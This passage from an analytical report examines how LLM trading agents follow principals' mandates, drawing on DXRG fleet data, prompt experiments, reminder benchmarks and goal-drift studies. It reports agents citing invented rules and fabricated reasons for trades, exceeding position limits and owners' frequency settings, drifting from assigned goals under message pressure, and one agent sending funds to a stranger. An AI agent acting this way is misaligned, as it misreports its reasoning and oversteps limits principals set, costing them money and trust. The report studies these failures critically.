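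Experiments that change only the goal are less open to the objection that the model was playing along with a fiction. In So's study, the fictional company was the same with and without the profit objective, so the fiction alone can't explain the difference in results. The objective may have led the model to play a more ruthless character, but the objective would still have caused the change. In the gambling study, setting a target had an effect even when the prompt called the game an "Investment Game" and didn't mention a casino. Showing the models an example of a player who kept raising the bets increased bankruptcies in only one of six comparisons, so simple imitation explains little of the result.

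A real trading agent may also rely partly on role-play. It receives a job description, an instruction and account data as text, much as it would in a simulation. If "maximise returns" leads it to act like a reckless trader in a novel, the broker will still execute its orders, and the principal will lose real money.

The objection does weaken any prediction about how often this happens. A model that recognises a simulation might take risks that it would avoid with someone's savings, or it might behave better because it suspects a test. Nesler's cautious bot was also trading pretend money. One useful test, which none of these studies ran, would be to give copies of the same model the same mandate and market data, tell half of them that the money is real and the other half that it isn't, and compare their orders.

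## How settings, prompt layout and hard limits turn an instruction into trades

The operating layer is the software between the principal's instruction and the executed trade. It adds the principal's settings and the provider's own rules to what the model reads, and checks the model's answer before any order is sent. The most detailed record of such software in use comes from DX Research Group (DXRG), which ran two fleets of trading agents in 2026, the first with real money.

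### Two fleets from one operator

DX Terminal Pro ran for 21 days in February and March. Its users put ether (ETH), a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 vaults, which are accounts controlled by code on a blockchain. An agent traded the money in each vault in a closed market of 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them. Users could change their instructions, pause the agent or withdraw money it hadn't invested, but they couldn't choose trades themselves. All the agents ran on one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The software called the model about every five minutes, and each time the model had to buy, sell or observe. Every trade cost 2.3% in fees.

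After the event, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) argued in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* that much of what the agents did depended on the software around the model. At the launch, DXRG had presented the event as a contest in writing instructions, where human strategy was supposedly the only variable because everyone had the same model and hardware.

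The second fleet, DXAP, opened in June. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) follows it to mid-August, by which time users had created more than 500 agents, with about 100 active at once. These agents traded perpetuals on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. A perpetual is a contract that follows an asset's price, never expires and can carry leverage. Most accounts held $10,000 of pretend money, and the simulation always executed their trades at exactly the current market price. A few users traded real money.

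Both papers come from DXRG, and outsiders can check only part of the record because the raw DXAP data are private. The company builds operating layers, so it has an interest in finding that they matter more than the model. But it did report poor results. The median return in DX Terminal Pro was 0.492, which presumably means the typical vault ended with about half its money, and only 16.2% of vaults finished in profit. Fees alone could cause a loss that large, since an agent that moves a whole vault into a token and back fifteen times loses half of it to fees. The DXAP fleet lost about $217,000, largely pretend money, in seven weeks and did worse than comparable human traders on the same exchange.

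### From a slider to an order

Owners in both systems set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification. In DX Terminal Pro, agents spent about 2% of their available ETH on a purchase at the lowest trade-size setting and about 95% at the highest. They traded in 2.8% of cycles at the lowest activity setting and 16.8% at the highest. With a cycle every five minutes, that comes to about 8 and 48 trades a day, so no slider setting suited an owner who wanted one trade a month.

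Owners could also write strategies in plain language, each with a priority and an expiry date. Before every decision, a template combined these strategies with the slider values, prices, the vault's holdings, recent decisions and a long list of operating rules. DXRG decided what the slider values meant, and the template turned some of them into sentences. For instance, if the risk slider was at 4 or 5, the template added that new and little-traded tokens were valid candidates.

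After the model answered, the software rejected any order that broke a hard limit.

| Layer in DX Terminal Pro | Example | What takes precedence over it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard order limits | Largest share of cash per trade, worst acceptable price, list of permitted tokens | Nothing the model reads or writes |
| High-priority text | "Sell 50% now" | Hard limits |
| Medium-priority text | "Prefer older tokens" | Hard limits and high-priority text |
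| Sliders | Trading activity at 2 | Hard limits, and high- and medium-priority text |
| Low-priority text | "Consider tokens with more holders" | All of the above |

Software enforced only the first row of the ranking. The rest was written in the prompt, so it depended on how well the model applied it. High-priority text could override the sliders only if it called for an action immediately or once some condition was met. While the agent waited for the condition, it was supposed to trade as the sliders indicated.

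Suppose an owner sets the activity slider to its lowest level, caps each trade at 10% of available cash, and writes a high-priority instruction to put everything into one token now. The model should ignore the slider, but it can't exceed the cap, so its first order spends 10% of the cash. Five minutes later it can spend 10% of what remains. If it continues at this pace, it will have invested 90% of the cash after 22 orders, in under two hours, without breaking the limit.

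### Small changes to the prompt

DXRG revised its prompt 24 times in about three weeks before the launch. To compare versions, it replayed 3,000 recorded situations, keeping the market data, holdings, strategies and slider settings the same. Such tests can establish the prompt's effects, at least for this model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified 4,900 samples of the agents' written reasoning by the reasons the agents gave.

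The prompt included a reminder that every trade cost 2.3% in fees. Agents cited fees in 3% of their reasoning when this reminder was in the eighth paragraph, and in 74% when it was in the first paragraph of the next version. Barton and colleagues report that the model, the wording and the market were the same. They also tried some new numerical guidelines in that version, so the reminder's position may not have been the only change, but the guidelines are unlikely to explain why agents cited fees more often.

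The order of instructions in the prompt also affected how the model prioritized them. When the passage on high-priority strategies came after the guidance on pace, the earlier guidance still accounted for 68.6% of the decisions to observe. The fix was to put the conditions for skipping the pace guidance ahead of that guidance.

DXRG's guidelines gave percentages for how often an agent should observe without trading at each activity level. DXRG meant them loosely, but the model treated them as targets. Agents at level 5, the highest, traded in 8.3% of cycles, less often than those at level 3 (10.7%) or level 4 (12.9%), so an owner who raised the setting from 4 to 5 to get more trades would have got fewer. Replacing the percentages with comparative language restored the right order. The model also treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target of equal holdings, and some agents rebalanced towards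 it in every cycle. These results are stronger evidence than the fee result because they concern actual trades, whereas the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused its decisions.

The agents also followed rules that nobody had written. In early tests, 57% of sell decisions cited invented rules such as "Rule A" or "Hierarchy rule #2". The share fell to 3% after DXRG removed wording that sounded like law, told the model that its past decisions were context and not precedent, and banned invented thresholds. Invented reasons were still common when the agents traded real money. Barton and colleagues found fabrications in 13.3% of trades early in the live event and 6.1% three weeks later, and in 41–54% of decisions to observe throughout. These figures cover different kinds of decisions from the 3%, so they don't measure how much of the improvement was lost.

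It is unclear whom some of the other repairs served. Before the launch, fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions to observe. DXRG called this "fee paralysis" and reduced it to below 10% by mentioning the fee alongside the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10–50%. A separate rule periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders with the leading token. The prompt described the falling price first, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding could have paid more. After DXRG rewrote the passage to put the compensation first, the share of ETH that agents invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

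The compensation fix gave the agents more accurate information about what they owned. But DXRG also judged a prompt to be better if it led agents to trade more and invest more of their capital. In a market where the typical vault lost about half its value, an agent that kept its cash because of the fees might have served its owner well. The users had joined a trading contest, so the company had some reason to treat idle money as a fault. Still, the measure a provider uses to tune its prompt is also a stated objective, and it can differ from what the owner wants.

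### A risk setting that ignores risk

In the DXAP fleet, agents used 0.425 more leverage for each step up the risk slider, so those at level 5 used about 1.7 more than those at level 1. Median leverage was 5. When owners named a leverage in their strategy text, the agents' actual leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. A number in the text seems to have influenced leverage at least as much as the slider did, which doesn't fit well with Barton and colleagues' conclusion that sliders and other parts of the operating layer determine behaviour more than anything in the text.

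Neither relationship is causal evidence, because owners chose their own settings. Someone who moves the risk slider to 5 probably also writes bolder instructions.

The agents didn't reduce their leverage when markets became more volatile. The researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by the volatility of the asset's hourly returns over the previous day.

| | Calmest sixth | Wildest sixth |
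|---|---|---|
| Hourly volatility | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5 | 5 |
| Median size of position | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Positions that ended in liquidation | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

The median leverage was also 5 in the four groups between these. At that leverage, the exchange liquidates (closes) a position after a price fall of just under 20%, because losses have nearly used up the money behind it. If hourly returns are independent, the calmest assets have a daily volatility of about 1.5%, so a 20% fall in a day is 13 standard deviations for them, compared with 2.3 for the wildest. An agent with a leverage of 5 on the calmest assets would need a leverage of about 0.9 on the wildest to keep the volatility of its position the same. Merton's rule, which divides by the square of volatility, would reduce the leverage further, to about 0.15, if both had the same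 expected return.

Although the comparison across volatility groups is descriptive, and volatile assets may have done worse for other reasons too, it shows a flaw in the setting itself. An owner who puts a risk slider at 3 presumably wants a steady amount of risk, but gets roughly steady leverage and a risk to the account that varies almost sixfold. A more capable model would do the same if it followed the setting faithfully. Requiring agents to calculate how close they were to liquidation didn't change how they sized positions. Barton and colleagues recommend adjusting leverage to volatility in the software that places the order.

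Of the 205 liquidations, 128 (62%) came from agents that combined a momentum strategy (buying what has recently risen) with the highest frequency setting. That combination made up about 11% of positions, and roughly 18% of those positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of all others. None of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequency settings were liquidated. The pattern involved 70 agents, though some owners may have run several. The settings weren't assigned at random, so we can't conclude that moving the frequency slider from 5 to 4 would have prevented the losses. The simulation also liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have, so with real money the losses would probably have come sooner and more often.

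### What the agent gets to see

Barton and colleagues describe only one result from the fleets as cleanly causal. DXAP agents saw a list of nine assets: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. These nine made up 46.5% of purchases, compared with the 8.9% expected if agents had chosen at random from the roughly 100 assets available.

That alone doesn't show that the list mattered, since agents might have sought out fast-moving assets anyway. If so, purchases should decline smoothly from the top gainer downwards. Instead they dropped sharply after the third asset, the last one on the list, which was bought 1.75 times as often as the fourth (uncertainty range 1.49 to 2.06). Assets on either side of the cutoff had similar market conditions, so the list is the most plausible cause of the drop. This method, called a regression discontinuity, supports a causal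 claim only near the cutoff and doesn't show how agents would have behaved without a list.

The list's effect on the owners' money is much less certain. Depending on the assumptions, sending those purchases elsewhere would have made a difference of $0 to $17,000. But the result shows that when a principal's instruction leaves a choice open, a designer can settle it by deciding how many rows to display.

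A shared display can also make many agents act at once. On the third day of DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents couldn't communicate, but they all read the same market data through the same model and template, and each purchase increased the volume and momentum that the others saw. Human speculators also rush into whatever is rising, and DXRG didn't isolate how much its software contributed to the rush. An owner who tells an agent to "buy strong tokens" may therefore buy at a price that a thousand similar agents have just pushed up.

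If the software matters this much, a better model may help less than expected. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, though Claude cost $203.61 to run and one of the Qwen models cost $8.25. This is only weak evidence that the model matters less, because none of the models chose noticeably better than chance. If short-term crypto prices are close to unpredictable, a better model would do little better than a worse one on this test. The test also gave every model the same fixed information, so it couldn't show whether one would have gathered better evidence.

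### When the text and the sliders disagree

An owner can easily give contradictory instructions, for instance by writing "never sell" and choosing the shortest holding time. According to Barton and colleagues, sliders overrode strategy text in DX Terminal Pro, but in DXAP the text routinely overrode the frequency slider, and agents traded far more often than their owners had set.

In DX Terminal Pro, the activity slider limited how much strategy text could increase trading, even though the final prompt ranked high- and medium-priority text above the sliders. At the lowest activity setting, agents with insistent strategy text traded in 3.95% of cycles, compared with 1.51% for the others. The text raised the trading rate about 2.6 times, but the rate was still far below the 16.8% for agents at the highest setting.

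The researchers didn't test why the systems differed, but the systems' designs suggest an explanation. In DX Terminal Pro, the software set the time of every decision and allowed at most one action per decision. The prompt also told agents to wait before trading the same token again unless high-priority text called for a specific action. "Trade aggressively" doesn't call for a specific action, so an agent that followed the prompt would use the slider setting instead. DXAP agents ran on schedules ranging from every 15 minutes to every four hours, but could also create triggers to run at other times. An agent told in text to trade frequently could therefore give itself more chances to trade, and apparently no hard limit forced it to follow the slider.

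Neither arrangement is always better. A slider that limits text protects an owner who writes something rash, but it can frustrate one who has explained a real need in words. In the house deposit example, the text contains the date and the sum, and no slider can express either. The owner needs to know in advance whether the slider or the text takes priority. The software could also check for contradictions before the first trade and ask the owner which instruction to follow, as Barton and colleagues propose.

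### Whether concrete instructions pay

The two papers give different comparisons for the DX Terminal Pro finding that owners with concrete instructions made a profit 4.2 times as often. In April, Barton and colleagues compared owners who specified exit conditions or parameter changes with owners who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. In September, they wrote that owners with concrete, numeric instructions were profitable 4.2 times as often as "the median".

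The September paper's wording is hard to reconcile with the other figures in the two papers. If it compares owners who gave concrete instructions with the typical owner, and 16.2% of owners made a profit, then 68% of those with concrete instructions must have done so. But the highest rate for any group in both papers is 41%, among 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy text but never the chat. If owners with concrete instructions did no better than that, the comparison group's rate was at most about 10%. This fits the April version, which compares them with owners who gave the vaguest instructions.

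The result is only an association. People who specify when to sell may have more trading experience or watch the account more closely. They may also have traded less, which would have helped in a market with such high fees. Owners who wrote mostly in Chinese also finished in profit more often than those who wrote mostly in English, and the researchers suggest activity and the precision of the instructions as possible explanations. Similar differences could explain the 4.2 figure. A fair test would randomly assign owners to write one kind of instruction or the other.

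The prompt tests give a better reason to make instructions concrete, but they also show that an agent may treat a rough figure as a rule. "Sell if it falls 15%" is useful to an owner who wants exactly that, but risky if she means 15% only as a rough idea.

### Strict rules and loose ones

*Strat-LLM* (Huang and Yu, 2026) tested a range of models at three levels of freedom. In the free mode, the model traded on its own judgement. In the guided mode, the prompt included four standard trading strategies that the model could adapt. In the strict mode, the model had to follow those strategies and cite the relevant clause. The simulated accounts started with one million dollars or yuan. Chinese shares rose during the test and US shares fell.

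| Model | Mode | Return, Chinese shares | Return, US shares | Largest drawdown, US shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 12.3% | −0.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Guided | 6.4% | −10.5% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Strict | 0.6% | −8.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Free | 6.4% | −14.7% | 29.2% |

Huang and Yu conclude that strict rules protect an account in a falling market, while freedom helps in a rising one. Gemini's returns fit this pattern, but its drawdown hardly changed. GPT-5.4 did better with strict rules in both markets.

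They also found that models that reasoned at length before answering did best without rules. With reasoning on, Kimi K2.5 earned 11.7% on Chinese shares in free mode and 9.1% in strict mode. With reasoning off, it earned 9.2% in free mode and 10.9% in strict mode. A medium-sized Qwen model did best under strict rules, and a larger one with guidance. These gaps of a few percentage points come from one market over a few months, and the study gives no margins of error.

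Some of the study's runs must have replayed past prices, despite its claim to have traded on live data throughout 2025. The US period ended in June, before GPT-5.4 and several of the other models existed. Those models may have learned in training how some of the shares performed.

The strict mode was also only an instruction in the prompt, and no software blocked orders that broke the rules. Its results therefore show how models respond to firm instructions but don't measure how well hard limits work.

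### Automatic exits

Of the 6,400 closed positions in the DXAP data, 43% were at least 3% ahead at some point within a day, yet almost half of these closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues examined what would have happened if every position had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain.

The rule improved the result by an average of 0.39% per position, or about $20 on a $5,000 position. About 60% of the gain came from avoiding the 205 liquidations, and without those positions the improvement was 0.17%. Eleven of the 16 exit rules tested did better than the agents' own decisions, so the finding doesn't depend on one lucky choice of numbers.

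This comparison is better evidence of causation than the slider results because it looks at two outcomes for the same position, so differences between agents or owners can't explain the gap. But if a position was liquidated, the alternative outcome has to be calculated. In a real crash, an exit order may be filled well below its trigger price, and an agent whose position closes early may use the money for another bad trade. Even the best of the 16 rules lost an average of 0.095% per position, although the uncertainty range included a small profit.

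Such a rule also has to reach the exchange. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions had no protective exit because the software had hit a quota and didn't retry. Barton and colleagues recommend placing the position and its exit as a single order, so that one can't exist without the other.

### What hard limits can and cannot repair

An agent can obey its limits and still lose money steadily. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, studied four agents their own company, Hygentra AI, had built. Each agent's model chose what to trade, in which direction, and where to set the stop (the price at which to accept a loss) and the profit target. Separate software carried out the trade. The agents closed 2,627 positions between February and August 2026, 18% of them with real orders and the rest in simulation.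 By value, 97.5% of losses were within the stops the agents had declared when opening the positions.

One of the four still lost an average of 0.043% per trade. If every loss had ended exactly at the stop, the average loss per trade would have been 0.023%. Given the average size of its gains and losses, it had to win 44.6% of its trades to break even, but it won only 42.5%. A stop limits how much one trade can lose, but it doesn't make the trade a good idea or limit how many more follow.

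Some of the limits also failed. One agent was limited to five open positions, but it held up to seven and exceeded the maximum for 28 days. It was the most profitable of the four, so its returns didn't reveal the breach. Software that checked the limit on every order would probably have prevented this. Naja and colleagues list the maximum among the rules in the prompt, which may explain the breach. In August, a configuration change switched off all automatic stops and profit targets for 13 days. A limit is therefore hard only while the running code enforces it, and a principal can't confirm that from a settings page.

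Limits work best against errors that are easy to define in advance. In DX Terminal Pro, the model's credentials let it exchange tokens but not withdraw funds or change the owner's settings, so even a badly confused agent couldn't do what Lobstar Wilde did and send a vault's contents to a stranger. The software also rejected orders for unknown tokens or for more money than the vault held. Of the orders that passed these checks, 99.9% went through. That figure measures whether the system carried out valid trades, so it could be just as high if the typical vault lost half its value. The permitted tokens were all memecoins, so a cautious agent could do little except hold ETH, which is itself volatile.

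A limit can protect an aim that the objective omits if the limit applies to the right quantity. Suppose the principal with $50,000 who needs $40,000 for a house deposit has a stop that restricts the loss on each trade to 2% of the account. Eleven losing trades in a row leave $40,037, and a twelfth leaves $39,236, which is too little for the deposit even though the agent respected the limit on every trade. A limit on the whole account would address this, for example by selling everything and ending all trading when the balance falls to $41,000. The extra $1,000 allows for sales at worse prices than expected, although a sudden crash could still use it up.

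The hard limits that Barton and colleagues describe for DX Terminal Pro apply to orders, prices and tokens, and include no such minimum for the vault. A provider could easily add one, but only the principal knows the right figure.

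## What happens when an instruction is given once, repeated or changed

A principal may write a mandate once and leave the agent to work under it for months. She may also revise or repeat it, and the software may repeat it too. Re-prompting means giving a running agent any further instruction. Re-grounding is a type of re-prompting in which the software automatically repeats the mandate unchanged. Both can counter drift, a change over time in how closely the agent's behaviour follows its mandate.

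Suppose a principal has $50,000 and needs $48,000 in a year. Her mandate requires the agent to keep half the account in the safe asset, but the agent's allocation has drifted to 36%. Under the same market assumptions as the earlier deposit examples, her position is as follows.

| | Share in the safe asset | Chance of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has drifted | 36% | 17% |
| A reminder brings it back to the mandate | 50% | 12% |
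| She revises the mandate to secure the $48,000 | 92% | 0% |

The reminder corrects the agent's drift, but most of the risk came from the mandate. If the mandate had been to "maximise returns", a drift towards caution would have helped her, and a reminder would have undone that benefit.

### An experiment with daily reminders

In *FinPersona-Bench*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) tested how reminders affect simulated trading. They gave each of 18 language models $10,000 and had it buy, sell or hold the market's only stock once a day for 200 trading days. Each agent had one of three investor profiles, which set a target for the percentage of the account held in cash: 100% for cautious, 50% for balanced and 20% for aggressive. The stock's price stayed flat, crashed or rose in a bubble. They ran each combination five times with different random price movements.

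The static version of each agent had its profile in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first. The re-grounded version also received a short reminder after each day's market data. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 only, the researchers added a placebo version, which received a legal notice of similar length in the same place.

In flat markets, the score was the average distance between the agent's cash and its target:

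D = (1/T) × Σ |C_t − C*|

Here C_t is the share of the account in cash on day t, C* is the target and T is the number of days. If the target is 100% and the agent always holds 40% in cash, D is 0.6.

| Market | Measure | Static | Re-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Average distance from the cash target | 0.391 | 0.342 |
| Flat | Average share in cash | 35.6% | 49.4% |
| Crash | Largest drawdown | 26.2% | 22.9% |
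| Bubble | Decisions that suited the share's true value | 85.9% | 78.4% |

All four differences were statistically significant, but they average over very different profiles. In flat markets, the reminder brought the cautious agent closer to its target in 17 of 18 models, the balanced agent in 11 and the aggressive agent in only 2. In the crash, reminders reduced the drawdown for 12 of the 18 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a 66% larger drawdown without them, while Qwen2.5-7B did much worse with them.

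The bubble result depends on how Safder and colleagues define a sensible decision. They compare each decision with the share's true value, which the agent can't see. An agent that holds only cash while the share is cheap scores badly, even if protecting capital is the goal set in its profile. The lower score may mean that the reminder worked and the cautious mandate was wrong for that market. Returns in the bubble did not differ significantly.

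The aggressive agent's reminder explains much of its poor result. The reminder was to buy when the trend is up and sell when it breaks, without hesitating, but in a flat market small trends start and break all the time. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reminder raised the agent's average distance from the 20% cash target from 0.19 to 0.30. Cash can't fall below zero, so a distance above 0.2 can only come from holding too much cash, and on some days the agent must have had at least half the account in cash. It apparently moved further from the target by following the reminder.

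### Whether the mandate fades

Safder and colleagues argue that a mandate loses influence as market data accumulate in the model's context, the text it receives when it makes a decision. They call this mandate salience decay. But they also describe the static agent as stateless, and in their formula its decision depends only on its profile and the current day's data. If the software works that way, market data don't accumulate in the context, and on day 200 the model receives the full profile followed by about as much text as on day 1.

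The reminder also did more than repeat the aggressive profile, which described someone quick to cut losses when proven wrong. It added an order to ignore small losses. The experiment therefore compares an agent that has only the profile with one that also has a blunter instruction. The placebo's results were much closer to the static agent's, which helps rule out the possibility that any extra text would have had the same effect. But the placebo can't separate the effect of repeating an instruction from the effect of adding a new one. For that, the static agent would have needed the reminder's text once, at the start.

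Neither the profiles nor the reminders include a cash target. The cautious profile states a preference for index funds, bonds and leading companies, so an agent could reasonably buy shares under it. The static cautious agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 held only about 10% in cash on average, so it can't have kept more than half the account in cash for 40 or more of the 200 days. It either moved away from its target early or never aimed for it.

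Another version supports this reading. The researchers replaced the cautious profile with two sentences that gave the target as a number. All three models tested this way then held exactly 100% in cash in the flat market, with or without reminders. Giving the number once worked better than repeating a vague description every day.

In the crash, the difference in drawdown between the static and re-grounded agents grew 4.4-fold from the first quarter of the simulation to the last. Safder and colleagues take this as a sign that the mandate kept fading, because a fixed difference in attitude to risk would produce a constant gap. That would be true of cash holdings, but not of drawdowns. If one agent always held 35% in cash and another always held 50%, the gap between their drawdowns would still widen as the market fell.

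| Fall in the share price | Loss with 35% in cash | Loss with 50% in cash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.25% | 2.5% | 0.75 points |
| 22% | 14.3% | 11% | 3.3 points |

The gap grows 4.4-fold even though neither agent changes its behaviour. The exact multiple depends on the size of the price falls, but if the difference in cash stays constant, the gap always widens as the price drops further.

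The flat-market results are better evidence of a change over time, because the distance from a cash target doesn't grow in this way. The static agents kept a steady distance from the target for about 100 days and then moved further away. But a stateless agent can move away from its target without forgetting anything. If it makes the same decision every day, to spend 1% of its remaining cash on shares, it has 37% of its original cash after 100 days and 13% after 200.

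A longer test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gives little evidence that the instruction fades steadily. Over 800 days, the static aggressive agent's average distance from its target was 0.188, the same as over 200 days. The cautious agent did move further from its target, but the reminder improved its score by only 0.04, compared with 0.17 in the shorter test. If forgetting worsened over time, the reminder should have helped more in the longer test.

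### How often to remind an agent

In an appendix, Safder and colleagues vary how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the reminder in a flat market. A classifier estimates the probability that the agent's written reasons come from the intended profile.

| Reminder | Aggressive | Cautious | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49.5% | 39.5% | 99.0% |
| Every 100 days | 59.7% | 43.1% | 98.4% |
| Every 25 days | 58.7% | 40.0% | 98.0% |
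| Every 5 days | 59.0% | 45.2% | 98.5% |
| Every day | 93.5% | 49.2% | 99.5% |

They suggest reminding the aggressive agent every day, the cautious agent every five days and the balanced agent never. But the classifier measures how an agent writes, so an agent that copies "As a Momentum Commander" from its reminder will sound more like the aggressive profile, whatever it does with the money. Daily reminders gave the aggressive agent its highest classifier score, 93.5%, but also its worst trading result by the benchmark's own measure, increasing its distance from the cash target from 0.20 to 0.33.

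The cautious agent's trades improved slightly. With daily reminders it held about 10% in cash instead of 4%, which is still far from 100%.

A reminder's content probably matters more than its frequency. "$48,000 must be available on 1 September" can do little harm even if the agent reads it in every cycle. "Be decisive" is riskier, because an agent that runs every minute would read it 390 times in a trading day and could treat each reading as a reason to trade.

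### Pressure from messages and from the agent's own past

Agents that do keep their history can drift for a different reason. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated fund. The agent's goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned, and no share was good for both. Drift was scored from 0 to 1, with 0 meaning that the agent invested as it did without any pressure.

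In one test, the system prompt gave the agent either a profit goal or an emissions goal. Emails and news articles then pushed it towards the other goal for 30 simulated quarters, but never ordered it to switch. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the models' final drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for emissions. The researchers then added a few sentences to the prompt, including "your one and only goal is to maximize profits". This greatly reduced the drift, although the agent received the words only once.

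In another test, the agents were told to pursue a temporary goal first and then return to the main one. A principal who writes "grow the account to $60,000, then move it into the safe asset" gives a similar instruction. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. They were worse at selling the shares they had bought for the temporary goal than at buying the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong kind of share in 240 runs. But after the longest first phase, and under pressure from messages, it left many of the old shares unsold, and its drift score for failing to sell was 0.72. An agent that stops buying shares at $60,000 but keeps the ones it has would leave most of a house deposit at risk.

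Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing what the agents could see of the first phase. When they replaced the history with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own responses with random text, drift increased with the number of such responses. When they emptied the history but kept the portfolio, drift no longer increased with the length of the first phase. These results suggest that agents copy their own past behaviour, but the evidence is not conclusive, because most of the correlations in the random-text test were not statistically significant. Even if agents do this, it can't explain the results of Safder and colleagues, whose static agents had no past behaviour to copy.

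Newer models drift much less under this kind of pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift*, giving a strongly worded profit goal to models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

The result changed when a newer model took over an account after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude, which work through a problem before answering, usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. A broker that upgrades an agent's model but keeps the old trading record could create the same situation, although few customers would have a record as one-sided as the experiment's.

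Menon and colleagues compared a prompt that only stated the goal forcefully with one that also required the agent to use its entire budget, including the shares it already held. GPT-5 mini improved the most with the second prompt, and most other models improved slightly or stayed about the same. A principal who changes her goal should therefore say what to do with existing holdings. An agent told to "buy only bonds from now on" could keep all the shares already in the account.

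### Long runs and shortened histories

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to make ordinary mistakes. If it gets each step right with probability r, and every step must be right, it completes H steps with probability

r^H

If each step independently has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that every step is correct is 72% for 16 steps and 0.04% for 390. A trading agent usually faces an easier task, because it can get the current balance from the broker in each cycle, so an old mistake need not affect the next decision. This calculation fits a task such as tracking which half of a position came from the customer's January deposit, if the agent keeps the tally itself.

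*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured this kind of decline in nine mostly older models. In the task most like an agent's work, the model had to call a tool to find each link in a hidden chain. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links, but only 13% of the time with sixteen. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 33% of the time with sixteen, which suggests that the rates for single models are noisy. The study's forecasts are less useful than its measurements. Given an average reliability of 0.61 per step, it predicts a 42% success rate over eight steps, but its own formula gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%.

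Shortening the history made performance decline faster in Mittal's other tasks, while emptying it stopped drift from growing in the trading experiments by Arike and colleagues. Both findings can be right, because a history contains facts the agent needs and past decisions it may copy, and cutting it removes both. The best design may carry over the mandate, the current holdings and any unfinished tasks, and leave out most of the old trades and the reasons for them. None of these studies tested that combination in a trading account.

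Behaviour also does not always get steadily worse as a run goes on. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, every model tested in a simulated vending business broke down in some runs and rarely recovered, but the breakdowns showed no clear relation to how full the model's context was. In the commerce simulation described earlier, misconduct declined over the year.

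### Old instructions that stay in memory

Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens after its software failed to save an important fact. Barton and colleagues found the reverse problem in DXAP, DXRG's second fleet of trading agents. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that had already been deleted from its settings, and it still cited this text three weeks later. The record doesn't show how many owners this happened to, but this case shows that deleting an instruction may not remove it from an agent's memory.

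The agents also had trouble keeping their memory files short. About two-thirds of the 77,269 memory operations were compactions, in which the agent rewrites its notes to save space, and 40% of these (roughly 20,000) made the file longer. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and losing money may give an agent more to write about.

Menon and colleagues produced a similar failure in a controlled test. After 15 steps with a profit goal, they changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, without sending a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. DX Terminal Pro ran on a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, so the result may not apply to its agents.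 Still, it suggests that a customer who edits a strategy on a settings page should also send the agent a message saying that the goal has changed.

In another test, the system prompt set a profit goal, and the message right after it was an instruction to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept the profit goal in every run, while both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the message. Menon and colleagues count following the message as a failure, because an agent should give priority to its system prompt. But if the broker wrote the system prompt and the principal wrote the message, she may want the agent to follow it. The model can't always distinguish the principal's revision from pressure by someone else, so the software needs to verify who sent the message.

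An instruction can also stay in memory and have little effect. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) simulated the 2024 US stock market and stored up to four traits in each agent's long-term memory. Every ten trading days, the agent decided whether to switch between trading on price patterns and trading on company accounts. In all four models tested, agents with a stored aversion to losses were more likely to stick with a style that had done badly. The other three traits, such as a tendency to follow the majority, produced only 2 statistically significant results in 12 tests, both with p-values just below the usual threshold. The study doesn't show whether those traits faded or never had much influence.

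Making DXAP agents restate a risk just before they traded didn't change the size of their positions. The agents stated how far the price could move before liquidation in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. Those positions ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Stating the danger probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents planning aggressive trades were more likely to mention it. The result still shows that an agent can repeat a warning correctly and then follow its settings.

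### How often to ask the client

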